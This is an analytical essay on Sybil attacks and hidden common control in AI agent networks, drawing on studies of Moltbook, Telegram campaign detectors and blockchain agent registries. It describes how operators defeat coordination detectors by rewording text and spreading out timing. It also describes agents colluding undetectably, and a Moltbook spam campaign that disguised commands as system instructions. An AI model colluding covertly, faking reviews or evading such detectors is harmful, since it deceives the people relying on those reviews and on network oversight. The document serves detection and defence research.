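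A rule changed for unrelated reasons can make it cheaper for one party to run many of a network's computers. In 2023 Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations, raised the number of relay computers that can share one internet address from two to eight, because addresses were scarce. Maleki and colleagues model an attacker who wants to control a quarter of the relays that hold Tor's directory of hidden services. The attacker would have to add 938 relays to the existing 2,814, which took 469 addresses under the old limit and takes 118 under the new one. The modelled cost of the attack fell by between 8% and 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to a relay. The study doesn't show that anyone took advantage of this.

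### Why a network without identity checks is unlikely to even out

In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) ask whether a network could use payments, instead of keeping out false identities, to lead people to run one node each and end up with similar amounts of power. A *node* is a computer that helps maintain the blockchain, and its power is the computing capacity or the stock of coins behind it.

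They call a system *(m, ε, δ)-decentralised* if at least m participants run nodes and the most powerful participant has at most 1 + ε times the power of the participant at the δ-th percentile. For example, a (1,000, 0.5, 10)-decentralised system has at least 1,000 participants, and the strongest has at most 1.5 times the power of the participant a tenth of the way up from the bottom. Full decentralisation means a large m with ε and δ both zero, so everyone has equal power.

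The main concept is *Sybil cost*, the extra cost that one party pays to run several nodes, compared with several parties running one each. Requiring a Sybil cost is stricter than requiring nodes to be expensive. If every node has to solve a puzzle that costs $5, ten nodes cost $50 whether they have one owner or ten, so the Sybil cost is zero. If an owner pays $5 for a first node and $10 for each further one, ten nodes cost a single owner $95 but would cost ten separate owners $50 in total, so the Sybil cost is $45.

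Kwon and colleagues show that a system certainly reaches the desired state in the long run if it meets four conditions:

- At least m nodes make a profit, so that enough participants have a reason to run one.
- Participants don't earn more by handing their power to a few others, as Bitcoin miners do when they join a pool.
- A participant doesn't earn more by splitting its power among several nodes.
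- The gap between the richest node and the node at the δ-th percentile eventually shrinks to the permitted size.

Paying small nodes more per unit of power can shrink the gap between them and large nodes, but only if a large enough Sybil cost makes it unprofitable for owners to split their power among many nodes. Suppose rewards are proportional to the square root of a node's power. A node with 100 units of power then earns ten times as much as a node with one unit, although it has a hundred times the power. If both reinvest, the small node grows faster and catches up. Without the Sybil cost, however, the owner of the 100 units can split them among 100 nodes and earn a hundred times as much as the small node, so the gap doesn't shrink.

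No other payment rule avoids the problem. If rewards rise more slowly than power, participants earn more by splitting into several nodes, and if rewards rise faster, they earn more by merging. Only rewards exactly proportional to power remove both incentives, but then rich and poor participants grow at the same average rate, and the gap between them closes only if small participants repeatedly win by luck while large ones lose. Favouring small participants directly would require identity checks, because without them the system can't tell which nodes belong to the same participant.

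Such luck is very unlikely. Kwon and colleagues consider a case in which the participant at the δ-th percentile starts with one ten-thousandth of the richest participant's power, and nobody can gain more than a tenth of the richest participant's starting power in one step. They calculate that the chance of the two ever becoming equal is below about 1 in 100,000, even with unlimited time.

Bitcoin's gap was wider than that when it was measured, though the figures are now historical. In one large mining pool, the median miner had less than 6.27 × 10⁻⁵ of the power of the largest, or about one part in 16,000. The ratio was below 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ for the miner at the 15th percentile and below 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ for the smallest. A few of the leading cryptocurrencies of September 2018 had a partial Sybil cost, but operators could avoid it by pretending their nodes belonged to different people.

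The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that participants pursue profit and reinvest it, and it concerns equality of power. If the largest operator holds 10% of the power and thousands of others share the rest, the network is very unequal, but no one party directs it. A trusted registrar could create a Sybil cost by charging owners more for each additional node, but the network would then depend on the registrar. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether a Sybil cost is possible without a trusted registrar.

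### Agents that cost almost nothing to copy

The simulation argument applies to AI agents more directly than to people, because agents are easy to copy. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for a knowledge base that agents maintain together, puts the marginal cost of a new agent identity near zero.

Its main protection is to give newcomers very little voting weight until they have earned a reputation. That works against a few false identities but not against thousands. If a newcomer has a hundredth of an established reviewer's weight, 1,000 newcomers outvote nine established reviewers. Making newcomers wait before they gain influence only delays a patient operator. Some people already run many agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million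 agents, an average of about 88 each. The figure doesn't show how many of those owners meant to deceive anyone.

Although a million dormant copies of an agent take up little more than disk space, a million copies that must all answer a difficult question within the same minute need an enormous amount of computing. Douceur's limit of ρ identities therefore still holds for agents that have to work simultaneously, but it offers weaker protection than it did because agents mostly run on rented computers. The limit now depends on how much computing a party can rent for the length of the test, rather than how much it owns. If the poorest honest reviewer can spend $1 on a test and a dishonest firm can spend $1,000, then ρ is 1,000.

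Sybil cost may even be negative for AI agents, meaning that one party pays less to run ten agents than ten parties pay in total to run one each. Suppose ten reviewers with separate owners each read the same 10,000-word file on the glove supplier. Their models process 100,000 words in total. A single operator can put the file through one model once, keep the intermediate results in memory and have the model play all ten reviewers. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* recommends this method as an honest way to save money. The saving is smaller if the reviewers read different documents, and it doesn't extend across different models. Where the method does save money, a network that rewards low prices will tend to attract operators who control many agents.

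One proposed remedy is to require regular human work for each identity. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) describes tasks that a person must solve within a time limit to keep an identity active. If one person can manage three identities in each period, 300 identities need at least 100 people, and the labor needed grows in proportion to the number of identities. That would make a large swarm expensive, provided that the designers can keep finding quick tasks that people can do and AI can't. A wealthy operator could still hire enough people to pass. The scheme wouldn't create a Sybil cost in the sense that Kwon and colleagues use, because a firm that hires 100 people pays roughly what 100 separate owners would give up in time.

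Kwon and colleagues' theorem applies less well to agent networks than their concept of Sybil cost does. Many agent networks don't pay members in proportion to computing power, and the ten glove reviewers don't need equal power for their majority to be useful. The theorem is most relevant to agent marketplaces where anyone can register and income buys more capacity.

Even if an outsider knew that each agent had a separate operator, they could not rule out collusion by reading the agents' messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can coordinate in ways that are "indistinguishable from benign interaction, even under full observability of communication".

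## What can patterns of behaviour reveal?

The simulation argument concerns what agents write, and it assumes a careful operator. Someone watching the ten glove reviewers can also see when each one posts, which suppliers it picks, how often it repeats itself and whose reviews it answers. A careful operator can disguise all of this too. Even when nobody is hiding anything, separately owned agents often share schedules, templates and instructions, which can produce the same patterns as a single operator would.

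Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Much as people do on Reddit, agents post in themed communities, comment on one another's posts and vote. They typically use OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer and wakes it at intervals. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that the owner writes files that set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

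### An imperfect answer key

On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the code the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to the database, and nobody had turned on the rules that restrict what a visitor can do with such a key. The database listed about 1.5 million agents and 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast a person could register agents, and people could post as "agents" by sending ordinary web requests.

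A list of owners is the closest researchers have come to ground truth about who controls the agents in a live network, but the list has several gaps.

The average of 88 agents per owner is probably too high. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) counted only 20,894 agents that had posted anything by 2 February, out of roughly 1.6 million registered. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) describe registration as a single web request, which a human confirms afterwards by email and with a post on X. Many of the 1.5 million agents may be registrations that nobody confirmed. Those agents would have no owner on the list, and the 17,000 owners would have far fewer than 88 each.

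The owners on the list are also accounts rather than people, so someone with ten throwaway accounts would appear as ten owners. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined 18,651 X accounts that owned agents. About 31% had no followers, and another 7% had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic sign-ups.

An agent's owner also isn't always the one acting. While the database was open, a stranger could take over any agent with one request. Even without a break-in, as *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes, researchers can't tell whether an agent acts by itself, follows a person's directions or is a person typing.

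A shared owner on the list is good evidence that two agents are under common control, but different owners are only weak evidence of separate control. Later researchers couldn't use the full list because Wiz deleted its copy, so they worked from public posts and profiles, which show the X handle linked to each agent.

### Regular posting

Li wanted to know which Moltbook agents were acting by themselves and which had people prompting them. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular cycle called a "heartbeat", so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while one whose owner keeps stepping in should not. Li measured this with the *coefficient of variation*, or CoV, of the gaps between an agent's posts:

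CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

An agent that waits 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has an average gap of 4 hours, a standard deviation of about 0.8 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. One that waits 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap, but a standard deviation of 6 hours and a CoV of 1.5.

Li collected posts and comments from 55,932 agents over two weeks. Only 9,838 had written the five posts the measure requires. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous (a CoV below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1). The other 29.9% fell in between.

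Regular posting is good evidence that software schedules the posts, but it doesn't indicate how many people control that software. If each of the ten glove reviewers posts every four hours, they will all have a CoV near zero, whether they belong to one firm or to ten.

Irregular posting is weaker evidence of human involvement than it seems. If a script is equally likely to post at any moment, the gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 1, so an operator can move an agent out of the "autonomous" class by adding one line of code. An agent can also leave that class without any action by its owner, because Moltbook agents repeatedly fetch their instructions from the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to those instructions in 40 days. Some changed how often agents posted, which would make a fully automatic agent appear irregular.

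Li had no agents whose status was known, so the main test of the method relied on a chance event. Moltbook went offline after the leak, and when it reopened on 3 February it had cancelled every agent's login. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first because automatic agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage and log them in again. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that 47.9% of the agents active from 3 to 6 February were regular, up from 9.2% before the outage, and says that automatic agents resumed first because nobody had to reconfigure them. The two figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations conflict over whether automatic agents needed their owners to log them in again.

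Li also gives inconsistent dates for the outage, calling it 44 hours long but dating it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. A start at the same time on 1 February would give 44 hours, and would fit 10a Labs' record of posts on the site as late as 20:53 on 31 January. The mistake doesn't affect the six-hour figure, but it leaves a day of normal activity out of Li's "before" period. Li, who went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, warns that errors may remain.

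### Four accounts, twelve seconds apart

Li also found more direct evidence of common control by comparing accounts with each other. Four accounts named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in Li's initial data, or 32.4%. Almost all of their comments with usable timestamps appeared on one day, 5 February. At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script that worked through the posts in order.

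Li calls this "sub-second coordination" in the abstract, which doesn't match the 12 seconds in the main analysis. Li does report gaps of a tenth of a second or less, but these seem to be between successive comments from the same account. Such short gaps are evidence that a script was posting, but not that the four accounts were working together.

A gap of 12 seconds between accounts would be more remarkable on a site for people than on Moltbook, where the median post got its first comment after 16 seconds, according to *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026). Two unrelated scripts that both watch for new posts would often arrive within seconds of each other. But Li's four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a post, and unrelated scripts that are both that late have less reason to arrive together. Li doesn't give the usual gap between equally busy accounts with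 unrelated owners, which would help show whether 12 seconds is unusual.

The wording of the comments seems to count against a single operator, as Li concedes. Li used a language model to score how similar pairs of comments were in meaning. Pairs from the same account scored 0.157 on average for these four accounts, compared with 0.258 for ordinary accounts. Li takes this unusual variety to mean either that there were several operators or that one operator varied the text on purpose.

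Li's comparison between the accounts may be more useful. Two comments from different accounts among the four scored 0.160, about the same as two comments from a single account. We would expect this if one program wrote all the comments and divided them among the four accounts, but four people using the same commenting tool could also produce this result.

Zhang and colleagues report that three of the four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts on the site. All three posts urged agents towards autonomy. Each had more than 585,000 points when about 27,000 agents were active, so someone had almost certainly inflated the votes. But another agent had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system, so several people could have used the same trick. A single operator still seems the most likely explanation, because the accounts share a theme, a day, a method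 and perhaps a stock of text, although four acquaintances using the same script would have left much the same record.

10a Labs describes a clearer case. On 31 January, an account called thehackerman posted a slogan about AI agents uniting 199 times in one minute. Seventeen minutes later, an account called Hackerclaw posted the same slogan 4,999 times in one minute. Within half an hour, both accounts had moved on to a new text, in which orders to upvote and follow were disguised as system instructions. 10a Labs thinks a single operator was probably behind both accounts. A copycat could have borrowed the slogan, but would also have had to switch to the same new text at about the same time. Matches like this are convincing because two strangers would have had no reason to choose the same arbitrary details.

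### Shared text, hours and names

Zhang and colleagues searched for hidden operators across the whole site, using nine days of posts and comments. They looked for four signals:

- **Duplicate text:** different agents post exactly the same thing.
- **Shared hours:** two agents are active in the same ten-minute windows.
- **Similar names:** agents have the same name followed by different numbers.
- **Self-replies:** an agent comments on its own posts.

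Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one signal. These signals are not enough to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that nearly one agent in seven belongs to a coordinated campaign.

An agent replying to itself is not evidence of a shared operator, since it involves only one agent. The study found 1,183 agents that did this. Some also showed other signals, so without self-replies the total would be between 2,551 and 3,734, or 9.4% to 13.7% of agents.

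Whether duplicate text suggests a single controller depends on what the text is. In the largest group, 136 agents posted an identical line of code 2,411 times. The line was a command to create units of a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. Unconnected people who each wanted some of the token would have posted the same command. Exact duplicates were common on Moltbook anyway, making up about half of all comments in the data.

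Zhang and colleagues compared when two agents were active by dividing the number of windows in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. This ratio, the *Jaccard similarity*, runs from 0 to 1. They found 160 pairs above 0.5. In the closest pair, both agents were active in 61 of the 64 windows in which either was, a score of 0.953. The number of windows matters as much as the score, because two agents that each post only once, in the same ten-minute window, also score 1.

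A match in 61 out of 64 windows is too close to be luck, but a common timetable could explain it. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote instructions for every agent to visit Moltbook's server once 30 minutes have passed since its last visit, fetch a checklist and carry it out. Suppose 300 agents with 300 different owners each post exactly every 30 minutes, so that each agent always posts in the first, middle or last ten minutes of the half hour. If the agents are spread evenly, there are 100 in each group, and any two agents in the same group have a score of 1. That gives 3 × (100 × 99 / 2) = 14,850 perfectly matched pairs, even though no two agents have the same owner.

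Real agents skip turns and drift off schedule, which must partly explain why the study found only 160 close pairs. Their owners' habits also create coincidences. Zhang and colleagues saw activity peak during North American and European business hours, although agents can run at any hour.

Similar names can be anywhere from very weak to fairly strong evidence that one party controls a set of agents. Li found that 31% of agents belonged to a group of at least three with the same basic name. One of the largest groups consisted of 125 agents with the basic name "Gpt", which many unconnected people would think of using. Zhang and colleagues found 141 agents called "coalition_node_" plus a number, which is much harder to explain unless somebody planned them. Even so, a club might hand out numbered names to members who each run their own agent.

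Only 20 agents showed three or more of the four signals. Seven of them had variants of the name FloClaw, which also turned up in Zhang and colleagues' searches for leaked passwords and cryptocurrency schemes. The 20 are much better candidates for common control than the other 3,700, though how much the signals strengthen one another depends on whether they have a common cause.

### False alarms among 372 million pairs

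Anyone who searches a large network for matching agents makes an enormous number of comparisons. With 27,270 agents, the number of pairs is

27,270 × 27,269 / 2 = 371,812,815,

or about 372 million. Suppose a test wrongly links two agents with separate owners only once in a million comparisons. That would be extraordinarily accurate, but if nearly all the pairs have separate owners, the test will still flag about 372 of them by mistake. Up to 744 agents could come under suspicion for nothing.

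How much a flag means then depends on how many true pairs there are to find. Suppose the test catches 80% of them:

| True pairs under common control | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 372 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 372 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 372 | 96% |

An investigator can't tell which row applies, because the search is meant to find out how many true pairs there are. Zhang and colleagues found 160 pairs, fewer than half the number of false flags this test would produce. Their method must therefore have a false-alarm rate below one in a million, but nobody can say how many of the 160 are real without knowing that rate.

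False matches are much less likely in the hospital group. Its ten reviewers make only 45 pairs, so the same test would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of flagging any pair by mistake. A match between reviewers four and seven would be even stronger evidence if the group had suspected them before looking at their timing, and weaker if someone had found it by searching a whole network for anything suspicious.

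Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a set of accounts known to be innocent. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that tests of bot detectors often pick these accounts at random, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they are. It recommends testing on people who post as often as bots do but don't coordinate. On Moltbook, the equivalent would be very busy agents whose owners have never met.

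### Links between agents

Comparing agents two at a time can miss a group that takes turns. Researchers therefore also draw a *graph*, a map of points joined by lines, and look for agents that repeatedly appear in the same places. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) built one from 30 days of Moltbook data, covering 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. They recorded a "coordination episode" whenever at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same item within ten minutes, and merged overlapping episodes. They drew a line between every two agents that took part in the same episode, and gave more weight to pairs that did so repeatedly.

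The researchers found 5,479 episodes of quick reactions to posts, which lasted four minutes and involved nearly nine agents on average. But the first comment on this site usually arrives within a minute, so five quick reactions may only mean that a post is interesting. In the resulting graph, the average agent is linked to about 50 others, and 97% of the agents are in a single connected cluster. If each link meant a shared operator, one party would be running almost the whole site.

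Mukherjee and colleagues treat coordination only as a warning sign, and point out that fan communities can look coordinated too. They picked out suspicious episodes using Moltbook's own spam labels, which they describe as noisy.

The study's main result is that coordinated posts got 506% more engagement in their first five days than similar posts without coordination. Some of that gap follows from the definition, because a post counts as coordinated only if several agents engaged with it quickly.

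The study also found that a single X handle, belonging to Moltbook's founder, was linked to 2,328 agents, about a fifth of the total. The next-largest handle was linked to four. At face value, this is the clearest case of common control on the site. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the founder's total to accounts he created for maintenance and testing.

That explanation is doubtful for at least some of the agents. All ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion carry the founder's handle. One of them, eudaemon_0, wrote a widely read warning about unsafe add-ons for agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reproduces its profile, which describes it as helping agents connect securely through a tool called ClaudeConnect. It doesn't sound like a test account. The founder may have been behind the site's most popular agents, or the site may have filled in the founder's handle wherever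 it had no other owner on record. In that second case, the 2,328 agents might have hundreds of different owners.

An investigator could check whether the founder really owns eudaemon_0. Owners confirm a new agent by posting on X, so if somebody else posted the confirmation, the founder's handle is probably a placeholder. Profiles that other researchers saved on different dates might also show a different owner.

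Who controls the accounts also affects measures of coordination and engagement. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out activity linked to the site's own accounts, the number of coordinated posts in their comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375, and the extra engagement fell from 506% to 365%.

### When operators vary their timing and text

None of the Moltbook studies could measure how many hidden operators it missed, because nobody knows the true number. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, avoided this problem by creating their own campaigns. They took real messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. They added groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, all written by a language model, to a copy of this data, without posting anything on Telegram itself. Each invented channel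 published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus up to four that pushed the campaign's fictional story.

They then tried five kinds of detector. Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector looks for | Score on a campaign it suits | Score after the operator adapts |
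|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 if each channel rewords the text |
| The same link within an hour | 1.00 | No useful signal if posts carry no link |
| Posts in the same two-minute slots | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 if posts are spread over six hours |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93, even after rewording | 0.74–0.80 if the story has no distinctive names |
| Similar meaning | 1.00, even across languages | 0.87–0.94 if channels push a vague story once a day |

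An operator with a language model can defeat the detectors in the top three rows at almost no cost. Comparing the meanings of posts worked much better, finding every campaign that posted four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

The quiet campaigns in the bottom row are harder to find than their score of 0.87 suggests. In these campaigns, each of the ten channels told a vague story once a day in its own voice. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found none from the campaign. To catch eight of the ten, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the roughly 195 real channels. That is about 32 false alarms, so about one flag in five would be correct.

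The errors were also uneven across groups. For the same quiet campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel had a different bias and flagged five of only eight Israeli channels (62.5%). Channels that relay the same news agencies post similar text, and the detectors wrongly classified this similarity as a campaign.

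Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulation in which language models wrote for the ordinary channels too, and every detector failed. The detector that compares meanings scored about 0.6, and it had to flag more than half of the innocent channels to catch 80% of the campaign. This was mainly because the simulated channels were so alike. By that detector's measure, a typical innocent channel in the simulation looked about 40 times more coordinated than a real-world one.

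A network of AI agents may be closer to this simulation than to Telegram, because language models write nearly all of the network's content. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since its channels all used one model and reacted to the same headlines, and the campaign channels published more cover posts than before. Agents that run on different models and do different jobs should vary more. But the ten glove reviewers all read the same accounts and safety notices and answer the same question, so they would sound alike even if they had ten separate, honest owners.

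The simulation also showed that a detector can mistake persuasion for control. When ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, some began to repeat its story in their own words. In each of two runs, the detector flagged about 65 innocent channels, including 11 that the campaign had won over. To tell persuaded channels from controlled ones, Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at an account's history, how its place in the network changes, and who influenced whom.

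A relying party usually has less evidence. Chocron and colleagues point out that the people an agent deals with can see its actions, accounts and network traffic, but none of these identifies the customer account that pays for its model.

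## What do payment trails, ownership records and administrative keys reveal?

An operator can cheaply give ten reviewers ten different writing styles, but somebody still has to pay to run them, and payments leave records. Banks and model vendors hold most of these records, and the hospital group can't see them. On a public blockchain, though, anyone can look up which account paid which, who owns each registered agent and, in many cases, who holds the keys that can change the software.

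All this evidence concerns accounts rather than people. A blockchain account is essentially a cryptographic key, and one person can create thousands for free.

### A public registry of agents and reviews

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ERC-8004, a standard for registering and reviewing AI agents on a blockchain. The standard launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. By 13 May, the three chains had 173,473 registered agents in total.

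The standard has three parts. The Identity Registry gives each agent a token that its owner can transfer and that links to a file describing the agent and its services. The Reputation Registry stores reviews, each with a number and up to two tags for what the number measures, such as "trust" or "liveness". The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of it on the three chains.

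Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

The Reputation Registry's only rule against cheating is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't review it. The rule applies to accounts, so an owner can open a second account, send it enough money for the fee and write the review from there. The median fee for a review was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Among the Base agents to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments, the median agent had received 70 cents, about 259 times the median fee on Base.

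A cheat may not even need a crowd. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, and its built-in summary is a plain average. To move the average of n reviews from m to t, a reviewer submits

(n + 1) × t − n × m.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, so a single score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Reviewing from many identities becomes useful when readers discard absurd scores or count how many reviewers agree.

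### Following the first payment

A new account normally can't write anything to a blockchain until someone sends it some of that chain's currency to pay the fee. Xiong and colleagues used that first payment to look for hidden operators.

Suppose the ten glove reviewers posted on this registry. Account P sends reviewers one and two their first coins, and reviewer two later sends reviewer three its first coins. Tracing these coins back to their source puts all three reviewers in one *funding tree* with P at the root. If P also sent reviewer four its first coins on another blockchain, reviewer four joins the group. Xiong and colleagues left out first payments from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money) because they regarded the contracts as shared infrastructure.

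They flagged the reviewers that shared a root, deleted those reviewers' scores and recalculated each agent's average from the remaining scores, but many agents had none left.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
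| Rated agents with no review left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The paper also contains a second, slightly different set of results, in which the shares of agents with no reviews left are 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%. The difference doesn't matter for most purposes, but among the Base agents that kept some reviews, the flagged reviews had lowered the median agent's score by 9 points in one set and by only 0.2 in the other.

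On Ethereum the flagged reviews mostly raised scores, and they did so for agents that could profit from higher ones. Of the agents that offered a service, 81% had at least one flagged review. Where such agents also had other reviews, removing the flagged ones cut the median score by 15.9 points. Ethereum also had few enough reviews for a small group to affect scores. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), an earlier collection, has 980 reviews from 197 accounts, or about five per account, and that average was about the same in May.

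In one of the groups whose reviews Xiong and colleagues examined, a single Ethereum account had funded nine reviewers, which wrote 90 reviews of just three agents. The figures imply that each of the nine reviewed all three agents, usually more than once. 89% of the scores were 100. Nine independent reviewers would be unlikely to do this.

A group of 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, all funded by one account, was far busier. They wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the reviews on that chain, including 6,295 in their busiest 24 hours. On average, nine of the 20 reviewed each agent, about eight times apiece. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, an odd choice for someone trying to promote an agent. Many of the reviews carried the tag "personality", so the group may have been an automated rating service, or a test of one, that happened to use 20 accounts.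 There is good evidence that one party controlled the accounts, but not that it intended to deceive anyone.

The most regular group was on Base, where a single operator had used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewers, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Fifty-six of the reviewers show the same sequence of eight transactions, ten reviews in a row, and then no further activity. A company that paid the first fees of 80 real customers might produce the shared funding, but not 56 identical sequences.

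The main search could not link these 80 reviewers through their funder because it ignored payments from smart contracts. Xiong and colleagues found them by checking the contract payments separately and working out who had ordered each one, which they managed for 155 of 157 reviewers.

### How many of the flags are right?

Many people buy their first coins at an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The exchange usually sends the coins from one of its own accounts, which may serve hundreds of thousands of customers, so two unrelated hospitals could have the same first funder.

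Xiong and colleagues report no minimum group size, no false-alarm rate and no step that removes exchanges' accounts. Leaving out smart contracts doesn't remove most of those accounts, since exchanges generally pay from ordinary ones. If all 3,073 reviewers on Base were separate, honest people, and nine in ten had bought their first coins from one of five large exchanges, the method would flag about 90% of them, almost exactly the published figure.

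The groups of 20 and 80 make it very unlikely that the reviewers were all honest strangers. But three groups aren't enough to show that the other flags are correct, and the paper's payment data give some reason for doubt. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of the 770 reviews that included a payment reference, and the same share of the reviews with no evidence of any dealings. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the payment references are worthless, because a reviewer can type in anything.

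However, Xiong and colleagues matched most of the references, 668 in all, to real payments into one marketplace's holding account. Only 57 of the 770 reviews were not flagged, so at least 611 flagged reviews must have cited a real payment. Their writers may have paid agents they owned, which would cost little more than the marketplace's cut, or copied references to other people's payments. They may also have been ordinary customers with a common funder, such as the marketplace or an exchange.

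An investigator could narrow this down by looking at the funder's other transactions. An account that sent 200,000 others their first coins is probably an exchange, and using the same exchange is almost no evidence of common control. If the account funded only the nine Ethereum reviewers, that would be strong evidence, and stronger still if the reviewers later sent their leftover coins back to it.

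The flagged share could also be too low. An operator who knows about funding trees can withdraw coins for each reviewer separately from several exchanges, and the reviewers will look like unrelated customers to anyone reading the blockchain. The exchanges would often know that the reviewers are connected, because many check customers' identities, but they don't publish that information.

Incoming payments can be as informative as outgoing ones. If reviewers four and seven are both paid into one account, they probably share an owner, or at least a platform that collects fees for them. In the registry data, though, much of this trail is lost because customers pay into the marketplace's shared holding account, which later pays the agents. Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between the addresses where agents are paid and the ones in the registry.

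### Evenly spread accounts

The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequal a set of holdings is. It equals the average difference between the holdings of two randomly chosen holders, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 if everybody holds the same amount, and close to 1 if one of very many holders has nearly everything.

Xiong and colleagues found that ownership of registered agents had a Gini coefficient of 0.733 on Ethereum, 0.708 on Base and only 0.133 on BNB Smart Chain. The top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum but 12.1% of those on BNB Smart Chain. Low ownership concentration doesn't show that no party dominates, however. On BNB Smart Chain, 59.2% of reviewers were flagged, and those reviewers wrote nearly all of the chain's reviews.

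The two findings are compatible because one concerns the accounts that own agents and the other concerns the 76 accounts that review them. But the low Gini coefficient is weaker evidence of separate owners than it looks. If one firm opens 10,000 accounts and puts one agent in each, the coefficient among them is 0. Roughly half the agents on BNB Smart Chain share the same stock description, which is about trading on several blockchains. They could belong to one party with many accounts, or to tens of thousands of customers of one product. In the second case, the owners would be separate, but one company might still write the agents' instructions.

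High coefficients can also mislead. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform for agents, looked like the owner of thousands of agents when it registered and received 6,975 identities on Base, but it transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Another project, Olas, keeps 605 identities in one shared contract, although each represents a different service. Neither record shows who can instruct the agents.

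### Counting who could block a decision

A relying party usually cares less about inequality than about how few parties could take over. The *Nakamoto coefficient* is the smallest number of parties whose combined share passes a critical threshold. The threshold is often one third because, under the n ≥ 3f + 1 rule, a network can no longer guarantee agreement once a third of its voting power is faulty.

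In a hypothetical network of twenty members with 5% of the votes each, six members hold 30%, which is less than one third, and seven hold 35%, so the coefficient is 7. If an investigator traces payments and finds that one firm controls nine of the members, that firm has 45% of the votes and the coefficient falls to 1, even though no votes were bought or sold.

*Voting-bloc entropy* approaches the problem by grouping members whose interests are close enough that they would vote alike, and then measuring how the votes are spread over the groups. One version uses the standard formula for entropy,

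H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of votes held by group i. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equal groups that would be equally spread out. With twenty separate members, H is 4.32 and the equivalent number is 20. Once nine of them form a bloc, H is 2.90 and the equivalent number is about 7.4.

| Measure | Twenty separate members | Nine members with one controller |
|---|---|---|
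| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.37 |
| Nakamoto coefficient, one third | 7 | 1 |
| Nakamoto coefficient, majority | 11 | 3 |
| Equal blocs, from voting-bloc entropy | 20 | 7.4 |

The firm can already block any decision that needs two thirds of the votes, even though the Gini coefficient in the last column seems moderate, at about half of what Xiong and colleagues found on Ethereum.

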